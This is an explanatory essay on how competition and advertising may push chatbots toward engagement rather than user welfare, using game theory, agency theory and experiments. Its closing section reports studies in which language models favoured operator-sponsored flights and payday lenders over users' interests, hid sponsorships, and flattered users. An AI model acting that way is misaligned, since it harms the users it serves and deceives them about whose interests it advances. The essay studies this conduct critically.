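# How competition between stakeholders pushes AI products toward engagement instead of user welfare

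## The parties, the measures and the claim

Consumer chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The companies that run them must satisfy users, the investors who pay for the computers and, increasingly, advertisers who want to reach those users. Since the mid-2010s, critics of the technology industry have argued that competition between such companies pushes them toward products that hold people's time and approval, even where a different design would leave people better off. The critics had social media and video sites in mind, but chatbots now have the same mix of free users, subscribers and advertisers, so the argument may apply to them too.

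### Who wants what

The provider is the company that builds or runs the product. A stakeholder is any party whose choices shape the product or who gains or loses from it. Stakeholders include users, investors, advertisers, regulators, and the shops and creators who reach people through the product.

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, has all of these. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Some pay nothing, and some pay $8 a month for a tier called Go. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads for both groups but not for users on more expensive subscriptions.

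Users mostly want help with tasks such as choosing software, learning a language or planning a renovation. They also want the help to be cheap, and here their interests overlap with advertisers', since OpenAI uses advertising money to help pay for the free and Go tiers. But when a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, her extra hours use up computing time without bringing in more money, so the provider needs her to renew.

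Advertisers want sales. Over 100,000 of them have run campaigns on ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns either pay by the click or bid for a result such as a purchase. So they don't pay directly for the time users spend. But in the format OpenAI first tested, ads appear beneath answers, so every further conversation about something people buy is another place to show one.

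Investors want a return, and OpenAI has told them where to expect it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on a person familiar with the presentations, reported a forecast of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by then, more than twice the present number. Advertising is still a small part of the business. OpenAI's finance chief put it at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported, against projected revenue of about $35 billion for the whole of 2026. (The comparison is rough, because an annual rate stretches a recent and perhaps unusually good period over twelve months.)

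### Engagement, user welfare and equilibrium

Engagement means measured use and approval, such as time spent, return visits, clicks and thumbs-up ratings. User welfare means how well off the product leaves its users, by their own considered judgement or by measured outcomes. A provider can measure engagement from its own logs at almost no cost, but to measure welfare it has to run a survey or a trial and wait for the results.

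Engagement and user welfare often rise together, since people come back to things that help them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes a case where they might not. Anthropic makes the rival chatbot Claude, which carries no ads and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Suppose a user mentions that he is sleeping badly. A provider without advertisers has good reason to have its assistant go through the likely causes, but one with advertisers also has a reason to look for a sale. Even ads shown separately from the answers reward the provider for longer and more frequent visits, though the most useful conversation may be short.

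Anthropic is an interested party here because it sells the ad-free alternative. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made much the same point before his company sold ads. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) quotes him at Harvard in October 2024 calling ads a "last resort" and saying that they "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company. OpenAI's advertising principles now promise that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This promise is not a measurement, and it covers only time, leaving out return visits and approval ratings, which are also forms of engagement.

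An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. It can still be a bad outcome. For example, a traffic jam is an equilibrium if every driver in it would lose even more time by turning off.

### A game with two chatbots

The following game is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make the argument easy to follow. Two providers each run a chatbot. Each chooses between a restrained design, which lets the conversation end once the user has what she came for, and an engaging design, which flatters her, brings up another topic to keep her talking and reminds her to come back. Each cell of the table lists the first provider's payoff, the second provider's payoff and users' welfare, in that order.

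| | Second provider restrained | Second provider engaging |
|---|---|---|
| First provider restrained | 5, 5; users 10 | 3, 6; users 6 |
| First provider engaging | 6, 3; users 6 | 4, 4; users 4 |

If the second provider is restrained, the first earns 5 by being restrained and 6 by being engaging. If the second is engaging, the first earns 3 by being restrained and 4 by being engaging. So the first provider earns more with the engaging design whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the second. Both choose it, so each earns 4 and users get 4. Everybody would have preferred the top left cell, where the providers earn 5 each and users get 10. But neither provider can get there alone, because the one that switches first drops from 4 to 3.

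If one provider switches to the engaging design and its rival does not, the first gains 1 and the rival loses 2, so their total falls from 10 to 9. Economists call this business stealing, which means gaining attention or customers by taking them from a rival without adding to the total.

The game assumes that the providers choose once. If they face the same choice every month, they might both stay restrained even without a contract. Suppose each provider stays restrained as long as the other does, but switches permanently to an engaging product if the other ever switches. The first to switch gains 1 that month and loses 1 in every later month. If a provider values each month's money at d times the previous month's, the losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 whenever d is at least one half. So two moderately patient providers could sustain the better outcome, provided that each can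 see what the other is doing, which is much harder for a slight warming of a chatbot's tone than for a new notification.

### The five premises

The numbers in the table are made up, so they can only show that the outcome is possible and are not evidence about real chatbots. The claim that actual markets have payoffs of this shape rests on five premises.

1. Engagement and user welfare diverge, so that a design can raise the one while lowering the other.
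2. The parties with influence over the provider reward engagement.
3. A provider that pushes engagement alone gains at its rivals' expense.
4. Users do not punish that provider by leaving.
5. No agreement, price or law prevents it.

If all five hold, each provider moves toward the engaging design and stays there, and users end up with less welfare than the same companies could have given them. Users may still be better off than with no chatbot at all, even at a welfare of 4. The product ruins itself only if the harm to users also damages the trust, user base or legal position on which the provider depends.

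The argument fails in different ways depending on which premise is false. If engagement and welfare go together, the providers still compete for engagement, but users benefit. In the table, this means swapping the 10 and the 4, so that competition leads both providers to the best result. If investors and advertisers do not reward engagement, a provider does not receive the extra 1 and has no reason to abandon the restrained design.

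The third premise is easier to overlook. If the engaging design raised a provider's payoff by 1 and left its rival's unchanged, both providers would still choose it and users would still lose. But a company with no rivals would make the same choice, so competition would not be the cause of the problem with the incentives.

If users do leave engaging products, the incentives reverse. Suppose a provider that is engaging alone earns 4, while its restrained rival picks up the departing users and earns 6. Restraint is then the better choice against either kind of rival, and competition protects users. A law or a charge on the engaging design can also make restraint the better choice. With the payoffs in the table, any charge above 1 is enough.

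Most of the premises are matters of degree, and they may hold for some users and products but not others. Free users might tolerate a design that makes business customers cancel. The claim could be true of an AI girlfriend app but false of a coding assistant.

### Two claims that resemble it

This argument is different from the complaint that a monopolist exploits its users, though people often confuse the two. In the two-chatbot game, a monopolist treats users better than two rivals do. A single company that owned both chatbots would earn 10 in total with two restrained designs, 9 with one and 8 with none, so it would choose restraint. The harm comes from each rival ignoring how its design reduces the other's payoff. This result depends on the numbers. If two engaging chatbots earned 7 each, the monopolist would choose them too, and its users would have nowhere else to go. When a new rival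 arrives, someone who blames monopoly expects products to treat users better, while someone who blames the race for engagement expects them to treat users no better, or worse.

The argument doesn't depend on the other complaint, that the managers are malicious, though some may be. A well-meaning manager who holds back while her rival pushes ahead earns 3 when she could have earned 4, and her investors can replace her. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who became the best-known critic of the attention business, told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that when a company's stock price depends on attention, "it's not really about ethics". Altman's dislike of advertising did not keep ads out of ChatGPT, though that doesn't prove competition forced the decision. The company's stated reason is wider access. So the good intentions of a provider's staff, even when sincere, are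 weak evidence that its product will serve users well.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea in this argument is that attention is scarce. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) puts in context. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, he argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions. Simon allowed that the paper might still be worth the cost, so time spent is not by itself evidence of harm.

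He wanted to know how to design organisations and technology that conserve attention, and management scholars have continued that work. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, begins from the same passage. Scarcity leads to a race only when somebody profits from taking attention and fears that a rival will take it first.

Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the general form of this race. Alexander collected cases in which competitors can get ahead by giving up something they all value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest follow or fail. In the end, everyone is in roughly the same position as before, but without the thing they gave up. His example of coffee growers is close to the case of chatbots. The growers can't let quality slip, because customers would taste the difference and buy elsewhere. But if a new pesticide raises the harvest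 and slowly sickens customers, who don't know about it, the growers who use it win. What sells best is then not quite what is best for customers.

Alexander also asked why the world isn't already much worse, and named four things that hold such races back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination through laws and customs. The fourth and fifth premises rule out the last two. Spare resources may also matter for AI, since a provider with plenty of investors' money can pass up some engagement while the money lasts.

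One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are wholly selfish, and that outcomes improve if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the two-chatbot game, 5 per cent concern for others is not enough. A provider prefers to match a restrained rival only if it puts more than a fifth of the weight on users' welfare and the rest on its own payoff. To hold back against a rival that pursues engagement, it must put more than a third on users' welfare. These thresholds depend on invented units, so they don't refute the reply, but they suggest that the degree of a company's concern matters, and that moderate concern works only if the company trusts its rival to share it.

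Harris applied the argument to consumer technology. By 2016 he was speaking of a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", a phrase quoted in *The Binge Breaker*, a profile in The Atlantic. He meant that companies competing for attention appeal to ever more basic impulses to get it. In his TED talk *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, Harris (2017) described this competition as a sequence. YouTube starts the next video automatically and gains a little viewing time; Netflix, losing share, does the same with episodes; Facebook then has to do it with the videos in its feed. Harris offered this as an illustration ("let's say that works really well"), not as a documented history, so it explains the third premise better than it supports it. He also quoted the head of Netflix, who had named sleep among the company's biggest competitors. Economists have since written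 formal models of companies competing for limited attention.

Harris also had a rule of thumb for the second premise. In *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, Harris (2017) advised judging a company's real goal by what the company is beholden to rather than by its mission statement.

By 2025 the dispute had moved on to AI. El and Zou borrowed Alexander's image for *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper on language models that compete for audiences, and Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traced the connection. The same year, in *AI Companion Piece*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that an AI companion built to help its user make friends and get out of the house need not lose to one built to extract as much as possible, so long as its maker set it apart and earned a good reputation. The writer Byrne Hobart answered that people would leave the companion that tried to improve them for "the one who loves them just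 the way they are". Mowshowitz agreed that some would, but still expected many to choose the better product if a company offered it.

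## Why time spent and user welfare come apart

The first premise is that a design can raise engagement while lowering user welfare. Many people say they waste hours on their phones but keep using them, and it isn't obvious that we should believe what they say over what they do. Economic models explain how people's behaviour can be a misleading guide to their welfare. One large experiment suggests that participants didn't want to spend about a third of their time on social media, though they seem to have wanted the rest. The evidence on chatbots is newer and more limited.

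### Reading wants from behaviour

Revealed preference is the assumption that what people do shows what they want. If a woman spends a free hour watching videos when she could have read or slept, an economist who makes this assumption infers that she valued the videos more. The assumption is attractive because the economist doesn't have to rely on what people say about themselves, which may be wrong, or decide what is good for them.

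Providers rely on the assumption because engagement is much easier to measure than welfare. When a provider tests two versions of a feed and keeps the one that people use for longer, it treats longer use as evidence of a better product. Chatbot makers do something similar when they train a model to produce answers that people approve of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) points out that this training also assumes that people's responses match their true interests.

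*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If it had been salad, the guest might well have wanted more. The host means well, and the provider in the paper's model likewise wants only to make its users happy, so whatever goes wrong in the model can't come from advertising or greed.

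### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control over whether she continues.

The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. While the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average value v, but for each item the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.

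So a session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The unwanted part runs for as long as the impulsive self keeps going after that, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

Expected use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) adds to use and subtracts from welfare. If p is zero, the term disappears and revealed preference works well, because use then increases only when content interests the user for longer.

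Suppose v is 2, W is 1, and a provider starts with the plain feed in the table below. The provider then tries two changes, one that makes the content interesting for longer and one that makes it more tempting.

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Items she views | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| More interesting | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 5/6 | 4/5 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

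Both changes raise use from 6 items to 10, so the provider can't distinguish them by session length. But the more interesting feed raises her welfare by 4, while the more tempting one lowers it by 4.

If the provider keeps raising p in the tempting feed, the user's consumption climbs to 12 items, where her welfare is zero. If p rises further, she stops opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". A provider could therefore see its usage numbers improve steadily until the user leaves. But she leaves only because her reflective self correctly predicts how the session will go, which real users may fail to do.

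Tempting content can also be good for the user, because things that appeal to impulse are often more enjoyable. Suppose that the value of each item is 2 + p instead of 2, with everything else as in the plain feed. Her welfare then rises from 6 to about 8.1 as p goes from zero to 0.59, and falls back to zero at p = 0.92. Use rises throughout, from 6 items at p = 0 to 7.5 at 0.59 and 17.5 at 0.92. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only until p reaches 0.59, after which her welfare falls as use grows.

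Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a provider that maximises use comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly the same value per item. When the two goals conflict, the content that maximises use is either more tempting than the content that maximises welfare, or holds the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item. Their example of the second case is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This case involves no weakness of will, and it may be the more likely problem for a chatbot that people use at work, which could spread one reply's content over five.

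### Can users train the algorithm?

Users may be able to fix this themselves by ignoring what they don't want until the algorithm learns. Shirali asks how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to accept an item, and her impulsive self decides how long to spend on it. The algorithm uses what she accepts and refuses to predict which items will hold her longest, and recommends those.

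In one of the paper's examples, a woman plays music while she works. Calm music helps her. Songs by her favourite singer distract her, but she listens to them for longer. Enough other listeners do want the singer that the algorithm starts by recommending the singer to everyone.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per step and the singer is worth 8. If she accepts the singer, she gets 8 at every step, starting now. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 at every later step. Let g be the value she puts on each step relative to the step before it. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − g) in total and refusing is worth 10g/(1 − g), so she should refuse only if g is above 0.8.

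Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − g), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the user considers. The critical horizon is the better reward divided by the difference between the two rewards, or 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm gets no evidence that she would have preferred something else. The better the singer is, the further ahead she has to look, so if the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 steps ahead.

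Now suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes 0.5 in effort. Without the button, she can signal disinterest only by refusing the song, which loses her the full 8. With it, she can press the button and still accept some of the songs. If she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music, she has to accept just under half of the songs, so that the singer no longer brings the algorithm any extra listening time. She then gets about 4 from the songs and loses 0.5 to the effort of clicking, which leaves her with 3.5 in the step where she previously got nothing. The critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25. The click is informative because listeners who want the singer have no reason to make it. It also has to take little effort, and in this example a click that took 4 would not help her at all.

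The model relies on the generous assumption that users know what each item is worth to them. That is doubtful in another of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. Someone in distress may not be able to tell that she is making no progress, let alone give up several comforting conversations to get a more useful one.

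### How much phone use people would rather avoid

These models show that use and welfare can diverge, but not by how much. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the gap in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

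A randomly chosen group got access to a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it on the spot. Nobody had to use the tool, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with revealed preference in its simple form, since a person who wants every minute she spends on an app has no reason to pay for a tool that limits her use.

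Separately, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, for three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, a habit effect that the two-selves model leaves out. Participants predicted the lasting effect quite accurately, yet those who knew the payments were coming hardly cut down in advance.

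Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. I trust the 22-minute figure more because it comes directly from the experiment, while the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about demand and habits.

The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. The study took place in 2020, when the pandemic had raised screen time. Simply adding such a tool to a phone would probably have a smaller effect.

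Participants also differed widely from the average. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, which covers the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They put the average welfare loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Paying participants to cut down raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. This small gain came mostly from better concentration, and happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The brief stresses that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it. So the experiment supports the first premise, which concerns the extra use that a design produces, but it doesn't show that social media leaves its users worse off overall.

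### What chatbots do to their users

The best experimental evidence on chatbots concerns users' approval rather than the time they spend. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or support a user more than the facts warrant. The longest experiment randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

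People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But they became less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this difference is causal evidence. A provider that looked only at ratings of the conversations would have chosen the sycophantic version and missed the cost. (In a separate experiment, most participants also preferred it when they could choose.)

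The harm was small, though. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people, and the sycophantic chatbot made no difference to their general mood. The researchers registered satisfaction with human contact as an exploratory measure, and they found no significant effect on two of their main measures, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people. They also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the result is weak evidence about other uses, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

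Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends against a chatbot that understood them without effort. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not randomise how understood they felt.

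Studies of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character, cover heavier use but mostly can't establish causes. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the companion service Character.AI. More intense use went with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27). But people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use (−0.48), and among them the link between intensity and well-being roughly vanished.

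"Intensity" here covers more than time, since five of its seven questions ask about emotional connection and daily routine. People who enjoy their chatbots may score high on both intensity and well-being because of that enjoyment. The survey also measured people only once, so it can't show whether companions make people lonely or lonely people turn to companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the result in more causal terms than the paper supports.

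Following people over time helps somewhat in working out whether chatbots affect their welfare. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, and using them may then deepen it, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the Reddit posts of companion users with those of similar people, before and after the users began. The users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but also more about loneliness. This matching rules out some alternative explanations, but not a private crisis that both led someone to a chatbot and changed what she wrote.

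By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube. Over a week, the relief returned after each use, and people underestimated how much they would benefit. If that is right, some people use companions less than would be good for them, and a design that encouraged them to use companions more could increase both engagement and welfare. But companions might also relieve loneliness for an hour and increase it over a year, and a week-long experiment would miss that harm.

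### Is it paternalism to disagree with users' choices?

One objection to all of this is that someone else is deciding what is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. But a man who planned to watch one episode and watched three may have made a bad plan. People also make resolutions because they sound respectable, and the things they enjoy without planning to also reflect their own preferences.

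The objection has force, but it isn't a reason to optimise for engagement instead. A provider has to rank content and choose a tone for its chatbot somehow, and if it ranks by time spent, it favours users' impulses over their considered preferences. Measuring welfare also doesn't force anything on anyone. Paternalism begins when a provider or government overrides a choice because of what it measured, and how serious that is depends on whose judgement went into the measurement.

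Limits that people set for themselves, especially ones they would pay for, largely avoid the problem. They put a user's earlier plan ahead of her later wish to scroll, but both are her own, and she can drop the limit the next day. They also don't restrict anyone else. About 42 per cent of participants in the phone experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and a compulsory cap would have restricted them for no benefit they recognised.

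Asking users afterwards whether they regret the time they spent also relies on their own judgement, and their answer depends on when they are asked. Right after a flattering conversation, it may measure little more than whether they liked the conversation, as the ratings in the sycophancy experiment suggest. Minimizing regret is also a poor goal by itself. In the two-selves model, a user who never opens the app has no regret, even if she would have enjoyed using it.

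Well-being scales are still partly paternalistic because researchers choose which questions users answer. Zhang and colleagues averaged six items, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging, so someone who cares little about belonging might score poorly even if her life suits her. Judging a user's own welfare by measures such as intellectual humility or hours spent with friends is fully paternalistic, because the researcher has decided in advance which direction is better. These measures may still matter for other reasons, such as the effect on the user's friends.

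People's valuations can still conflict when welfare is measured by willingness to pay, even though this seems the most respectful measure because it accepts those valuations as they are. The same person may pay for another episode at midnight and, the next morning, pay for an app that blocks the service.

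## Several paying parties and one product

A provider has reason to respect what users want only if somebody rewards it for doing so or its own managers insist. The second premise is that the parties with influence over the provider reward engagement instead. Economists have a theory of decision-makers who answer to several paying parties at once. It explains how a provider could serve all its payers faithfully while harming its users. In experiments from 2026, many chatbots favoured a sponsor over a user when their operator suggested it.

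### Serving everyone who pays

In common agency, several parties with different aims each reward one decision-maker. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) treats this as a kind of auction. Each party lists what it would pay for each action the decision-maker might take. The decision-maker adds up the offers for each action, subtracts what the action would cost it, and picks the action that leaves it with the most. Such decision-makers include a waiter whose regular customers tip for quick service and a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry later.

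Suppose the offers are truthful, meaning that a party that values one action at 3 more than another also offers 3 more for it. Bernheim and Whinston prove that the decision-maker then takes the action with the highest total value to the parties and itself. They also give two reasons to expect truthful offers. Whatever the others offer, a party always has a truthful offer that serves it as well as any other offer it could make. And if the parties can talk to each other, only the outcomes of truthful offers are stable, because otherwise some group of parties would agree to change its offers.

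Without such talks, the parties can get stuck. In one of the paper's examples, two bidders want an object that the seller could split between them. Splitting it is worth 12 to them in total, and giving it all to one bidder is worth 8 at most. But if each bids 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts, neither can gain by changing only their own bid, and the object stays in one piece. Advertisers could get stuck the same way if they would all benefit from a calmer chatbot but none offers to pay for one, because a single offer would not change the design.

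### Who is missing from the auction

The total that the decision-maker maximises includes only the parties that make offers. Bernheim and Whinston also consider parties whose rewards are not equally effective, and find that each party's interests count in proportion to how much the decision-maker gains for each unit the party gives up. A party with nothing to offer therefore has no weight in the decision, however much it stands to lose.

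In an invented example, a provider chooses how hard to push for engagement, from x = 0 to x = 1. Its advertisers and investors together gain 8x. Users lose 16x², so their losses are small under mild pressure but grow quickly as it increases. If users' losses carry a weight of w, the provider maximises 8x − 16wx². Its best choice is x = 1/(4w), capped at 1.

| Weight on users' losses | Pressure x | Gain to advertisers and investors | Loss to users | Total |
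|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

If the provider gives user welfare a weight of a quarter or less, it pushes engagement as hard as it can, just as it would if it ignored user welfare.

Users would have good reason to outbid the advertisers. Going from x = 1 to x = 0.25 would cost the advertisers and investors 6 and save users 15. But a billion people with a small stake each can't easily make a joint offer. A subscription is a poor substitute because it sets one price for the whole product, so users can't pay for each reduction in pressure. Users may still have some influence if they can leave, or if the provider cares about them for its own reasons, which in the model would count as a cost of the harmful action.

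At x = 1, the provider does exactly what its payers want, so better cooperation between advertisers and investors would not help users in this example, and worse cooperation might help them.

### When payers can't see the work

Advertisers see clicks and sales but not how a company trained its chatbot, and investors see little more than revenue and user numbers. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses this case, in which payers can't observe the action they are paying for and have to tie their rewards to results that depend partly on luck.

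They find that separate payers can do as well as a united group under some conditions, for example if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk or has no preference among the actions. Otherwise they usually do worse. When the hidden action is effort, and more effort requires pay that varies more with results, separate payers encourage too little of it. Suppose ten advertisers would each gain 10 if a provider worked harder to keep its chatbot's answers trustworthy, and the stronger incentives would cost 40 in total. As a group they would pay 40 to gain 100, but each advertiser acting separately compares its own gain of 10 with the full cost, so none pays.

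This hurts chatbot users if advertisers pay too little for accuracy, but helps them if advertisers pay too little for work on making the product harder to put down. The effect may also be small for a large company, which can absorb a bad month with any one advertiser and is therefore nearly indifferent to risk. It is probably larger for the company's managers, whose bonuses and jobs may depend on a few numbers.

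Bernheim and Whinston suggest that payers could fix the problem by sending all their rewards through an intermediary. But this works only if none of them can deal with the decision-maker directly.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

Managers also have to divide their effort between tasks, and some tasks are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when tasks compete for a person's time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. An employer who cares about all the tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well and the worker would respond to a reward for it.

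For example, a product manager might divide her week between bringing users back and checking whether the chatbot's advice served them well. She can see return visits the next morning. The effects of bad advice may take a year to show up, and they are hard to separate from everything else that happened to the user. On a fixed salary, she might do some of both out of professional pride. If her employer adds a bonus for return visits, every hour she spends checking advice costs her money, and she will probably do less of it. This could happen even if her employer valued both tasks equally. OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward signals for its GPT-4o model.

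This is harder to fix when there are several payers, because they may disagree about which task matters. *Incentives in Common Agency* describes multiple tasks and disagreement among payers as major obstacles to strong incentives. It proposes a monitoring scheme that could ease both if the agent becomes tolerant enough of risk as he gets richer.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

Advertisers began paying for ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. In May, OpenAI opened a tool that let small businesses buy ads themselves, and it announced that the annual rate had reached $1 billion by the end of August. Advertising's share of the company's revenue is growing quickly but is still small, so subscribers and business customers probably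 have more influence than advertisers for now.

OpenAI says that ads are always labelled, that they are separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them, and that advertisers can't see private conversations. The ad system does use the current conversation to choose a relevant ad, and in some countries it may also use a user's wider history, depending on her settings.

If the separation holds, advertisers can reward OpenAI for having more conversations in which an ad fits, but not for changing the advice. Most campaigns pay for clicks or results, so a three-hour conversation about loneliness may be worth less to advertisers than five minutes about running shoes. Advertising therefore rewards some kinds of engagement much more than others, which means the second premise is only partly true of it. The separation may become harder to maintain, because OpenAI plans to explore "more native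 ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

OpenAI measures more than clicks. In March, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August, the company said its trust measures remained strong, without giving figures. Measuring trust gives some protection against the multitask problem. But a user who trusts a biased recommendation will also report high trust, so these measures could stay strong while the advice got worse.

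### What chatbots do when an operator favours a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what can happen without the separation. They gave 23 language models the job of a travel assistant on a booking site. In the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to a model, they suggested prioritising certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the model free to decline. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsor's flight and one that cost roughly half as much. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's opinion of particular airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

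All but five of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1, when set to reason first, mentioned a sponsor's flight in about 94 per cent of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned a sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had done comparatively well at protecting users' money, failed to disclose it 98 per cent of the time.

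The most serious results concern payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote certain lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, but each of the other nine models in this test did so at least 60 per cent of the time. The models behaved better when a user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors sold study services. They all tried to solve the problem, and GPT-5.1 never added an advertisement, although Grok 4.1 Fast did in 47 per cent of its replies.

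Obedience to their operator can't fully explain why the models recommended the sponsor, because they differed widely under the same instructions. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the operator told them to consider only the customer's interests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini did not, and often still recommended it in more than 90 per cent of trials.

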